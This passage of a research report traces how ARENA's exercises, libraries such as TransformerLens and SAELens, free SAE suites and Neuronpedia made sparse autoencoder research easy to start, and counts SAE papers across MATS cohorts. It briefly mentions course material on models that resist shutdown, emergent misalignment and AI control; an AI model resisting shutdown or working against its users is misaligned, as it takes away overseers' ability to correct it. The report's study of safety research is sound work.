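Someone who has done this knows what a dashboard leaves out, which a person who has only browsed finished dashboards might not think to check. For example, a latent's strongest examples may all be about Django, while most of its weaker activations are about something else.

The learner then searches for latents that matter for indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Cunningham and colleagues had also used. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already worked out which attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, perform this task in GPT-2 small. The SAEs in this exercise were trained on the output of the attention layers.

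One common way to find the latents that matter is to estimate how far each one pushes the model towards the right name. An active latent adds its decoder direction, multiplied by its value, to the model's running total. If that direction raises the score for "Mary" relative to "John" by 0.2 per unit, a latent with a value of 3 raises it by 0.6. This estimate ignores anything later layers do with the latent's output. The learner can rank the latents by this estimate and read the texts that activate the top few. Starting from a behaviour is closer to research than picking latents at random from a dashboard, because the learner can be wrong about which latents matter and can test the answer by changing them.

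The next part covers circuits, which are groups of latents that work together across layers. Learners write code to calculate the gradient between two latents, which is how much the later one changes relative to a small change in the earlier one. If raising the earlier latent by 0.1 raises the later one by 0.03, the gradient is 0.3. That figure holds only for one particular text and for small changes in the earlier latent, since a larger change might switch other latents on or off.

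This limitation is one reason the exercises introduce transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, so its latents replace the layer's computation. The connections between the latents of different transcoders depend much less on the particular text, which makes circuits much easier to trace.

Learners train a new SAE near the end of the exercises. SAELens supplies the training code, so they mainly choose settings and read charts of measures such as the reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Four worked cases cover a one-layer model trained on children's stories, a two-layer model that has only attention layers, Google's Gemma-2B, and OthelloGPT, which predicts moves in the board game Othello. With OthelloGPT, learners can work out the state of the board from the moves and see whether a latent follows it, a check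 that the language models don't allow.

Kaieda advises people with little memory on their computers to skip the Gemma sections, use the parts with GPT-2, or rent a graphics card.

### SAEs in the 2026 course

McDougall reorganised the material in February 2026 and described the changes in *New ARENA material*. The SAE set had become very long, so he split it into one half on using individual SAEs and another on SAE circuits. He extended the circuits half to cover attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another as a model produces a particular output. Learners first write code from scratch to build a graph and remove its unimportant connections, and then use a library that does this for them.

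None of the SAE material seems to have disappeared, but it became a smaller part of the course. In 2024, SAEs and superposition had their own subsection in the interpretability chapter. By August 2026, Kaieda counted 12 sets of exercises in that chapter, three of them about SAEs or superposition. The set on using individual SAEs is now in a subsection on representations, along with linear probes, steering and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The set on SAE circuits is in a subsection on circuits, with the one on indirect object identification. The toy models are in a third subsection, with studies of small networks. McDougall announced eight new sets in the February post, and only the one on attribution graphs builds on SAE methods. Five of the others form a new chapter on alignment science, which covers topics such as models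 that resist being shut down.

SAEs probably take up less than a quarter of the taught course, although they account for three of the 12 sets. In 2023, ARENA gave interpretability eight days. Four were compulsory, and on the other four participants chose from the remaining sets, including the one on superposition. The 2026 runs covered transformers and interpretability together in one five-day week. ARENA's repository describes every set in the chapter except the first two as optional, although Kaieda suspected that this note was out of date. ARENA's report on the May and June 2026 run lists 11 topics for the week, two of which are SAEs and superposition, but doesn't give the hours for any topic. Some participants in that run reported getting only about halfway through the week's intended material. A person could therefore complete ARENA in 2026 with very little experience of SAEs.

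ARENA used to tell people to complete the exercises without an AI coding assistant, so that they would understand details such as the matrix multiplications. McDougall now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Kaieda used Anthropic's Claude Code and found it helpful for understanding why a solution was correct and for trying experiments outside the course. Someone who works this way may write much less code than a learner did in 2023.

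### How the other exercises compare

ARENA made several other research topics easy to start. In the exercise set on indirect object identification, learners replicate the original study of attention heads in GPT-2 small. They use path patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another along a chosen route. McDougall's own path patching code had many complicated variants, so he made the simplest one the first exercise. Other sets cover a network that checks whether brackets are balanced and a small network that has learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

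In the exercises on function vectors, learners extract a vector from a model performing a task such as giving antonyms. They then insert it into a run on a different prompt to see whether the model starts giving antonyms. In the newer exercises on linear probes, they replicate a study that found a direction separating true statements from false ones. Learners can easily measure how well a probe works by testing it on labelled statements it wasn't trained on.

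These exercises have explanations and solutions, as the SAE ones do. Well-made exercises can help explain why newcomers chose interpretability, but they do little to explain why newcomers chose SAEs over probes or circuits. McDougall thinks a good exercise set should cover an active area of research, combine theory with code and need little computing power. He left out causal tracing, an influential method for locating facts in a model, partly because few people were still working on it and partly because he thought it would be unsatisfying to implement. By these standards, SAEs entered the course because researchers were already working on them and beginners could try them with little computing power. The exercises therefore probably strengthened an existing trend.

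### What participants did afterwards

Participants end the taught course with a week-long capstone project of their own choice. If the SAE exercises steered people towards SAE research, the capstones should be among the first places to show it, but little has been published about them. ARENA reported that the capstones in its 2023 run generally far exceeded expectations, and it was particularly impressed by those in its fourth run, in autumn 2024. It doesn't list the capstone topics in its reports on the two 2026 runs.

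The available examples of capstone projects don't focus on SAEs. In its call for applications to the seventh run, ARENA suggested applying the method from the indirect-object study to other circuits, or improving path patching. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a capstone on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly much more widely. Two examples can't establish what most participants did. Capstones are also weak evidence of what participants went on to research, because they last only a week, and from the fifth run onward ARENA has also used that week for career advice.

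Participants liked interpretability, according to ARENA's surveys, though the published results include no separate questions about SAEs. In January and February 2026, 15 of the 29 participants named interpretability as their favourite part of the course. On average, they rated their own competence in it at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after, and estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken 3.2 weeks. In the next run, 9 of 26 participants chose interpretability as their favourite and 8 chose reinforcement learning. One participant asked whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability as the industry's priorities shifted.

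At the end of ARENA's fourth run, four of the 33 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety and another 24 were applying or planning to apply. ARENA says some alumni have joined MATS, a fellowship where they could do SAE research for months. The number who joined because of the SAE exercises is unknown.

The in-person course reaches only about 30 people at a time, and most people who use the exercises probably never attend it. By August 2026, 777 people or groups had made their own copy of the repository on GitHub, and learners can use the browser notebooks without making one. ARENA's surveys don't cover people who use the exercises outside the course.

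### What the toy exercise makes too easy

The toy exercise has a correct answer because the learner creates the features. For their synthetic data, Elhage and colleagues drew feature strengths uniformly between 0 and 1. They called this choice arbitrary and thought distributions with many weak values and a few strong ones would have been just as natural. They mostly gave every feature the same sparsity.

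McDougall simplified the SAE exercises further by making all the features equally important. Learners can set a feature's importance in the toy model by typing a number, but they have to estimate it in a language model. When a reader asked how, McDougall suggested that importance would be the average amount by which a feature reduces the model's prediction loss. The reader had already tried something similar, training a multiplier for each activation as a measure of importance, and had gained only 1–2% in accuracy.

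The learner also knows that there are five features, so choosing the size of the SAE is easy. With a language model, nobody knows how many latents are enough, and a latent that looks wrong might be a fault in the SAE or a feature that people find strange. No test function can distinguish the two. In the language-model exercises, the supplied tests can confirm that the learner calculated a latent's values correctly, but not that the latent corresponds to something the model represents.

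*Methodological disaster zone*, a teaching text from Stanford, points out that SAEs have a uniqueness problem even when reconstruction is perfect. In the toy model with a dead latent, for example, either four or five latents could rebuild each of the five features perfectly, so a perfect reconstruction didn't show which dictionary was right.

In that case the sparsity penalty favoured the correct dictionary, but it doesn't always. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always appear together, each at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activity of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them would give the same reconstruction with an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the SAE merges the two features. A learner would notice the missing arrow in a toy model, but in a language model the merged latent might look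 sensible on a dashboard.

Some of ARENA's newer exercises prepare learners for results that look right but aren't. McDougall wrote in 2026 that he wanted the material to draw attention to ways this kind of work can fail. In his example, from the exercises on emergent misalignment, learners receive a failed steering experiment and have to find out what went wrong inside the model.

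## What work did the libraries and ready-trained autoencoders remove?

ARENA gives its learners code that is already set up for the experiment. Someone starting their own SAE project on a language model has to do seven tasks, and in early 2023 they had to write most of the code for those tasks.

| Step | Work without a library | Where people could later get it ready-made |
|---|---|---|
| Get activations | Copy numbers out of the language model while it runs | TransformerLens |
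| Store or stream them | Save them to disk, or feed them to the SAE in shuffled batches | SAELens |
| Train | Code the SAE and its loss, and search for good settings | SAELens, or an SAE that others had trained |
| Revive dead latents | Detect them and restart them | SAELens |
| Evaluate | Put the reconstruction back into the model and measure the damage | SAELens and TransformerLens |
| Find top-activating texts | Run the model on many texts and keep the strongest examples for each latent | Neuronpedia |
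| Label latents | Read the examples, or pay for a language model to read them | Neuronpedia |

The SAE itself is easy to code, since its two equations take only a few lines. Most of the work was moving hundreds of millions of activation vectors out of the language model, and then finding out what thousands of latents represented.

### Getting at the activations

Software for running language models normally returns only the final prediction. To see or change anything computed earlier, a programmer attaches a hook, which is a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point. PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, supports hooks, but the programmer has to write one for each point and remove it afterwards. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in six lines of plain PyTorch that switches on three neurons in Llama 3.1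 8B, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

TransformerLens comes with hooks already in place and gives them the same names in every model it supports. This example uses the loading method that most SAE projects relied on, and assumes that `sae` is an SAE the user has already loaded:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

text = "Mary and John went to the shop"
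model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2", device="cpu")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
x = cache["blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"]

def substitute(x, hook):
    return sae.decode(sae.encode(x))

loss = model.run_with_hooks(text, return_type="loss",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", substitute)])
```

`run_with_cache` returns the model's predictions and a cache of the intermediate activations, stored by name. Layer numbers start at 0, so `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering the ninth layer. `x` contains 768 numbers for each token. The last command runs the substitution test, in which the hook swaps in the SAE's reconstruction, and returns the resulting loss.

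Nanda wrote TransformerLens out of frustration. He recalls in its documentation that when he tried independent research, he found excellent public software for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. He modelled the core features on Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built inside Anthropic.

Bloom later maintained the library, and in spring 2024 he asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over. Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that in his first month he merged about 30 contributions, many of which had been waiting for some time, from around 20 people. Users often complained to him that the library lacked the model they wanted. Adding a new type of model meant translating it into the library's single implementation, which was slow and error-prone.

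Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, became the primary maintainer in February 2026 and released a redesigned version that April. The library now runs the original version of a model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and attaches hooks to it (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It supports 48 types of model, compared with roughly two dozen families in version 2.0.

The old loading method adjusted a model's weights in ways that altered its internal activations without changing its predictions, while the new one keeps the original weights. An SAE trained under the old method may therefore receive slightly different inputs under the new one unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

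Researchers could also use nnsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, instead of TransformerLens. The three-neuron experiment takes three lines of code in nnsight, and adding one setting runs it on a shared service that keeps large models loaded. Samuel Marks and others wrote dictionary_learning, which trains SAEs on activations that nnsight extracts.

TransformerLens, like most of ARENA's exercises, made it easier to enter interpretability in general, not SAE research in particular. Its documentation lists eight pieces of research that used it, on subjects such as modular addition, probing and circuits, and none is about SAEs.

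### From Bloom's training code to SAELens

SAELens began as a program that Bloom wrote while at MATS just to train SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. In February 2024 he released one SAE for the input to each of the model's 12 layers, each with 24,576 latents. He chose GPT-2 small partly because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively.

He then turned the program into SAELens, a package for other people. In its early documentation, *SAE Lens*, he wrote that the code would create value mainly by making it easy for people with relatively little expertise to train SAEs. He also wanted research to feel like play.

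To train an SAE, the user filled in one list of settings, including the language model, the point in the model to read activations from, the training text and the number of latents. Bloom supplied values that worked for GPT-2 small, such as a penalty weight of 0.00008, and warned that other models would need different values. McDougall had written the code that drew the dashboards.

The package also dealt with dead latents, using a method from Anthropic called ghost gradients. The method temporarily replaces ReLU with an exponential function for dead latents and trains them to reconstruct what the other latents missed. If a dead latent's input is −2, the exponential is about 0.14 and still changes with the input, so the latent can learn again.

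Bloom's first version had a bug: it applied ReLU before the exponential, so every negative input produced exactly 1 and the encoder still received no gradient. Someone noticed within a day of the February release. The SAEs were good anyway, and the later layers had few dead latents because Bloom had made the dictionaries smaller. A fix to a shared library reaches everyone who updates, but all its users have the bug until someone finds it.

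Loading a trained SAE also became simpler. At first, users had to give the full name of a file in Bloom's online collection. By version 3 of SAELens, later in 2024, they needed only one command and a short name. Bloom and David Chanin maintained the package at that time. TransformerLens had briefly offered its own class for attaching SAEs to a model, but Meyer removed it in version 2.0 and sent users to SAELens.

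SAELens version 6, released on 14 July 2025 according to the release list in piwheels' *sae-lens*, reorganised the training code. Decode Research now documents how to use SAELens with nnsight or ordinary Hugging Face models, and how to load SAEs from other libraries. One of its tutorials covers training SAEs on synthetic data. Riggs and Cunningham had to write their own code for this in 2023.

EleutherAI's more minimal library has few settings and can start training from a single command. It uses a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Because the user sets k directly, there is no sparsity penalty to tune or to shrink the latents' values.

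### The cost of a run on GPT-2 small

The size of Bloom's SAEs makes it possible to estimate what a newcomer would have needed to train one. The encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pairing of a dimension with a latent:

2 × 768 × 24,576 = 37,748,736 weights

At 4 bytes each, the weights take up about 151 MB. Training also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to about 600 MB. This fits easily on a gaming graphics card.

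The activations are a bigger problem. Bloom trained on 300 million tokens, and at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number they would fill:

300,000,000 × 768 × 2 bytes = 460.8 GB

Storing activations from all 12 layers would take about 5.5 TB. SAELens avoids this by running the language model during training and keeping only a shuffled buffer of recent activations. With the settings in Bloom's example, the buffer holds about 524,000 vectors, or 1.6 GB at 32 bits per number. SAELens shuffles them because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and have similar activations.

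Streaming activations requires running the language model again for every new SAE. EleutherAI's library also computes activations during training, which, according to its documentation, makes it slower to compare settings on the same data.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running the language model takes about two. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its layers. Suppose a graphics card manages 10 trillion operations per second in practice, about half the rated 32-bit speed of an A100. Bloom gave times for two of his runs, which allow a check:

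| Latents | Tokens | Operations for the SAE | Operations for GPT-2 | Estimated time | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 300 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 hours | 3 hours |
| About 50,000 | 1 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 17 hours | 20 hours |

The close agreement is partly luck, because the card's speed is a guess, but the ratio between the two runs doesn't depend on that guess. The shorter run needed about a fifth of the arithmetic and took about a seventh of the time, so most of the saving came from training a smaller SAE on less text. Bloom's improvements to the method still mattered, because they let the shorter run give similar results.

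If 20 hours of training cost about $10, the three hours needed for one layer cost about $1.50, and all 12 layers cost about $18. Newcomers who used ready-trained SAEs for GPT-2 small therefore saved very little money, but they didn't need the time and skill to get a training run to work.

### Suites for larger models

Training SAEs on larger models takes far more computing power. In August 2024, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 if each level of sparsity counts separately. Training them took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. That is roughly half a million times as much as the three-hour run on GPT-2 small used.

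Storing 8 billion tokens of activations from one point in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model took about 100 TiB. The team saved about 20 PiB in all, around 200 times as much. Unlike a newcomer with one card, they expected to train many SAEs on the same activations. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days would typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating it once more. Training a single SAE at full speed still meant reading more than 1 GiB from disk every second, so they built servers that let several training runs share the same data.

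Lieberum and colleagues said they released their SAEs because SAEs can be very expensive and difficult to train, unlike probes or steering vectors, and this had limited research outside industry. A newcomer who only wanted the cheapest method would have trained a probe. Beginners could take on an SAE project with models of this size only because Google had already paid for the training.

*Gemma Scope* uses JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leave it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 0.9 stays the same. The penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on their size, so it doesn't shrink the values as the older penalty does. Someone who downloaded these SAEs got a remedy for shrinkage without implementing it.

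Two months later, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes at each of four points in each of the 32 layers. A quarter of them are transcoders. One of the team's stated aims was to save other researchers from retraining the same SAEs, and they hoped a shared set would give the field a common language.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* followed on 19 December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says that fundamental research on SAEs is no longer a priority for them, but that they hope the suite will still be useful to others. The supply of free SAEs therefore grew even after one of the main suppliers had shifted its own research to other priorities.

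The release also includes advice for people who don't know which SAE to choose. Google DeepMind recommends that most users looking for latents connected with a behaviour start with a residual stream SAE that has about 262,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active at once. For tracing circuits, it recommends transcoders, possibly with only about 16,000 latents to reduce computation.

McDougall is the first author of the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), and the team planned to move ARENA's exercises to the new suite. *Gemma Scope 2* still describes good suites of SAEs as resource-intensive compared with probes and steering vectors.

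### Looking up latents on Neuronpedia

A trained SAE comes as two large matrices with no explanation of what any latent means. Neuronpedia's dashboards show each latent's strongest examples, so a researcher doesn't have to run the model on a large body of text to find them.

Neuronpedia started as a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. It collected over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. In early 2024, with Bloom setting the direction, the site dropped the game and began to serve SAE researchers. Johnny Lin worked on it full time with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs were among the first on the site, and other researchers could apply to add theirs with a form that took less than five minutes.

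Shared labels save money as well as time. In 2023, Riggs and Cunningham expected to pay 20 cents per query. At that price, with one query per latent, labelling one of Bloom's SAEs would have cost about $4,900, over 3,000 times as much as training it. Labelling all 12 would have cost about $59,000.

Established researchers found this useful too. In the acknowledgements of *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the team thanks Lin for labelling tools that made its analysis of individual latents "much easier".

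According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, visitors can now search for latents, test them on their own text and use them to steer a model with "no setup and no GPU", so someone can begin an SAE project without installing anything. By August 2026, the Neuronpedia home page also promoted tools for tracing circuits and for translating activations directly into text, so SAEs had become one of several methods on the site.

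A hosted service can disappear, however, unlike SAE weights that people have downloaded. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a website and programming interface for exploring an SAE on Llama 3 8B but withdrew both in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### How the supply could set the question

A newcomer who relied on ready-trained SAEs could only study the models that had them:

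| Release | Language models | Layers covered | Latents per SAE | SAEs trained on chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, February 2024 | GPT-2 small | All 12, residual stream only | 24,576 | None |
| *Gemma Scope*, August 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Three layers of 9B |
| *Llama Scope*, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 32,000 and 128,000 | None |
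| *Gemma Scope 2*, December 2025 | Gemma 3 (five sizes) | All | 16,000 to 1 million | Every size |

The factor in the last column probably affected the choice of topic most. Safety researchers often want to know why a chat model refuses a request or gives in to a trick, and this behaviour comes largely from training that the base model hasn't had. To study it in 2024, they could use SAEs from three layers of one Gemma model, or apply a base model's SAEs to its chat version and hope they still worked. It was much easier to start on questions about grammar or simple facts in a base model.

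*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses *Gemma Scope 2* to study what further training changes inside a model. This calls for comparable SAEs from before and after the training. *Gemma Scope 2* provides them because the team started each chat SAE from the corresponding base SAE.

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often SAE papers used each of these models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers of all kinds and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%. They suggest that engineering difficulties were part of the reason, since better open models were available. But Bloom trained SAEs for GPT-2 small because people were already studying it, so a paper that uses his SAEs might have studied GPT-2 small even without them.

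There are also few figures on how much the libraries were used. SAELens had 58 contributors in December 2025, according to Decode Research's GitHub page, and 1,220 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, in February 2026. These figures leave out downloads, citations and packages that depend on SAELens. Even those could not show that the library drew anyone to the subject, because people who had already decided to work on SAEs would have downloaded it too.

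### What stayed hard

Large models remained difficult to study even with free SAEs, because researchers still had to run the language model. At 2 bytes per weight, Gemma 2 27B needs 54 GB of memory, while an RTX 3090 has 24 GB. The SAEs can also be large: one with a million latents for Gemma 2 9B has about 7.5 billion weights, nearly as many as the model itself. Training new SAEs takes even more hardware. EleutherAI's example, which trains SAEs on every second layer of Llama 3 8B, uses eight graphics cards with up to 48 GB each.

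Evaluation could also go wrong even when the code ran without errors, as soon happened with Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs. He had reported that substituting the SAE's output at layer 1 raised the model's loss only from 3.3 to 3.33. Another researcher tested the same SAE on text from the same source and got a loss of 6.45. In terms of perplexity, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 630 equally likely tokens instead of 28.

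They suspected bugs in each other's code and compared padding, datasets and offsets. Riggs found that text length caused the difference. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, partly because short passages take less compute, and the SAEs got much worse on anything longer. When the other researcher also limited passages to 128 tokens, the results matched. A beginner who gave one of these SAEs a full page of text would have gotten worse results without seeing an error message.

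Lieberum and colleagues released standard measurements for every SAE in *Gemma Scope*, but noted that researchers still hadn't agreed on a reliable one.

Judging a label is harder still. Shu and colleagues describe two kinds of label, one based on the texts that activate a latent and the other on the tokens the latent makes more likely. The two can differ, and recent work suggests that the token-based labels better predict how the latent will affect what the model writes. The activating texts also contain many irrelevant words. One remedy is to delete words as long as at least half of the activation remains, but this adds false examples as well as relevant ones.

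Neuronpedia can supply a plausible label for a latent in seconds, but a careful researcher still has to look for texts that the label wrongly includes or leaves out, and change the latent to see how the model responds. Automatic scores don't replace these checks, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained and random models.

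By 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) could do much of the remaining set-up. Orchestra Research's *sparse-autoencoder-training* is a file of instructions for agents on how to train and analyse SAEs with version 6 of SAELens. Larson was working on a tool that would use Claude to draft the code for adding new types of model to TransformerLens. These examples don't show how much time such help saved.

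Coding agents may have saved only a modest amount of work on a standard GPT-2 small experiment, because the libraries had already reduced the code to a few lines. Agents probably help more with unusual models and with topics that never had a library like SAELens. If so, they should reduce the head start that SAE projects had over other research.

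## How much of the fellowships' research was on sparse autoencoders, and when did that change?

People could begin a project alone with the exercises, libraries and downloaded SAEs, but a fellowship could turn it into months of paid work under a mentor. MATS has published enough about its cohorts for a rough count of SAE papers up to summer 2024. The count needs careful interpretation because scholars only partly chose what they worked on.

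### How MATS matched people to projects

MATS chooses its mentors first. For the winter of 2023–24, prospective mentors sent in expressions of interest, and MATS's leaders considered how much each research agenda might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of the person and the agenda, and what the person would do without MATS. They then decided how many scholars each mentor could take. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any.

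The mentors then picked scholars to suit their own projects. MATS admitted 63 of its 429 applicants, but the acceptance rate ranged from 2.6% for one mentor to 33% for another. Mentors set their own entrance questions. One asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. Another asked what applicants could find out about a model's training data from its outputs alone. For summer 2025, MATS still had each mentor review applications independently, and advised applicants that one strong application might be better than several moderate ones.

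After a scholar was admitted, the mentor most commonly shaped the project without dictating it. Some mentors assigned topics or offered a list. In its call for the following winter, MATS (2024) said that mentors differed in, among other things, how much they influenced the choice of project.

Every scholar also had to write a research plan explaining which danger from AI the project addressed and how the project would help. MATS alumni marked the plans out of 100, with 60 points for these two explanations. But the plan was due halfway through the ten-week research phase, by which time most scholars had presumably settled on a topic. MATS's leaders and the mentors had decided months earlier which research they thought was important.

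Someone who wanted to work on SAEs at MATS needed a mentor who wanted that too. Applicants had some influence because they chose which mentors to apply to, and MATS noted that mechanistic interpretability was popular with both applicants and mentors. But the number of SAE projects still depended heavily on a few mentors and how many places they received.

### Nanda's work test

Neel Nanda ran one of the larger groups, or streams. For winter 2023–24, he asked applicants to spend about 10 hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress. He accepted 30 of them for about a month of remote training, and 10 went on to the research phase, where they made up about a sixth of the MATS cohort.

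In the first three weeks of training, Nanda did research live in front of the group and lectured on SAEs and the field's core techniques. The trainees read four papers together, including *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic had published only that October. They also debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful. They then did a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda decided who would continue based mainly on the results. The successful pairs kept working on their sprint projects in the research phase, so a topic that suited a two-week sprint could become a paper.

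A timed application test favours topics that need little set-up. If an applicant has ten hours and spends six getting a new kind of experiment to run, four are left for research. An applicant who loads a ready-trained SAE and has it working within an hour has nine left. By this reasoning, the free tools gave SAE projects an advantage in the application itself, although other topics with good software, such as circuits in GPT-2 small, benefited similarly.

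The test also favoured people who had already learned the tools. In the version Nanda used in August 2025, applicants had about 12 hours, or 20 at most, but could spend as long as they liked on general learning beforehand. Someone who had worked through the ARENA exercises could therefore begin the timed work with those skills. Nanda also offered applicants a folder of text files to give to a language model, with ARENA's tutorials and the source code of the main libraries. The file he recommended most was about 600,000 tokens long. Similarly, when MATS asked scholars to rate their own technical skill, its example for mechanistic interpretability was how well they could use TransformerLens.

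Applicants needed more than speed to get in. Nanda ideally wanted to learn something new from an application, through a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. He also valued scepticism and clear writing. An applicant who collected a dozen plausible-looking latents and stopped there would probably have done badly. Without a breakdown of applications by topic, we can only guess how the test affected the number of SAE projects.

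### The retrospective on winter 2023–24

MATS ended that programme with a two-day symposium where scholars presented their projects. The whole first day was on interpretability. In its retrospective, MATS reported that 52% of the presentations featured interpretability research and that 37% of the talks were on mechanistic interpretability.

The two figures appear to differ because MATS sorted the same talks twice, first by research agenda, where mechanistic interpretability was one entry, and then into broader groups of agendas. If so, about 15% of the talks were about some other kind of interpretability. The 37% is also much higher than the previous cohort's figure. MATS's *Summer 2023* puts mechanistic interpretability at about a fifth of projects, and evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do at about a third.

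MATS thought mechanistic interpretability had become over-represented. It said it would reduce its share in the next cohort and include more work on evaluations, scalable oversight and control. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, and control aims to prevent harm even from a system that is working against its users.) MATS also planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors.

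MATS estimated that about 500 people were doing technical AI safety research, so its roughly 60 scholars equalled about an eighth of the field. It warned that supporting too many mentors with the same style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field. Nanda's ten scholars alone equalled about 2% of the estimated 500.

Scholars had also begun to use the new SAE tools together. During the programme, some organised an "interpathon" with Neuronpedia, and some invited Logan Riggs, a co-author of the 2023 replications, to give a talk. But the 52% and 37% figures both include research on circuits and other subjects unrelated to SAEs, so neither is the share of research on SAEs alone.

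### A count of SAE papers by cohort

MATS lists research papers, with abstracts, for several of its past cohorts, which allows a more specific count. In the table below, a paper counts as SAE research if its title or abstract names SAEs, transcoders or dictionary learning. The mechanistic interpretability column includes those papers and any others mainly about explaining a model's internal workings. That column involves more judgement. For example, it excludes papers on steering, which is changing a model's activations mainly to control its behaviour.

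| Cohort | Fellows | Papers listed | Mechanistic interpretability | SAEs | SAE share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 16% |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 35 | 17 | 11 | 31% |

MATS's *Winter 2023*, which covers the 2022–23 cohort, mentions a mechanistic interpretability study group that the scholars ran themselves, but lists nothing on SAEs. The only SAE paper from summer 2023 is by Cunningham and colleagues. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists three SAE papers for the 2023–24 cohort, on transcoders, on SAEs for attention layers, and on a way of training SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions. MATS lists 11 SAE papers for summer 2024.

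The number of SAE papers rose from 3 to 11 just after MATS decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability still made up just under half of the listed papers, but the SAE share of those grew from a third to about two thirds. SAE research accounted for all the growth, since the number of papers on other interpretability topics stayed at six. MATS may still have given interpretability a smaller share of its places, because these projects could have produced more papers per person.

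The share looks smaller when measured in people. MATS names its fellows on each paper, and 16 of them, about 18% of a cohort of 90, worked on the 11 SAE papers from summer 2024. The same calculation gives 10% for the previous winter and 2% for summer 2023. These percentages are probably too low, because many fellows have no listed paper and some of them may have worked on SAEs.

Other problems with the lists could make the count too high or too low. They leave out forum posts, including the MATS post on feature suppression and Joseph Bloom's release of SAEs for GPT-2 small, both from the winter of 2023–24. Adding those two would raise that winter's total from three to five. The lists also group papers by cohort, not publication date, so the one for summer 2024 includes *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which came out in 2025. With only 19 papers, adding or removing one changes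 the share by about five percentage points. The rise from none to 11 is too large to be explained by such errors, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

The count also covers only MATS and leaves out other programmes that prepare people for AI safety research, such as LASR Labs, SPAR and the Astra Fellowship. Astra ran in Berkeley in the same winter as the 2023–24 MATS cohort.

Seven of the 11 papers from summer 2024 are mainly about SAEs themselves. Three propose new designs, including BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token while fixing the average. The other four are about how to judge an SAE or whether its latents are the right units. The remaining four of the 11 papers use SAEs mainly to explain or change what a language model does, for example to find out how it recognises people it knows facts about. Improving or checking SAEs suited newcomers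 who could train one on a small model and compare it with an existing one.

That cohort's 11 SAE papers had 346 citations in total by MATS's count, fewer than the 389 for a single paper showing that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses requests. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues had 1,062 citations, the most of any paper on the four lists. It was also the oldest SAE paper on those lists, and later work on the method had an obvious reason to cite it.

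### A few mentors behind most of the papers

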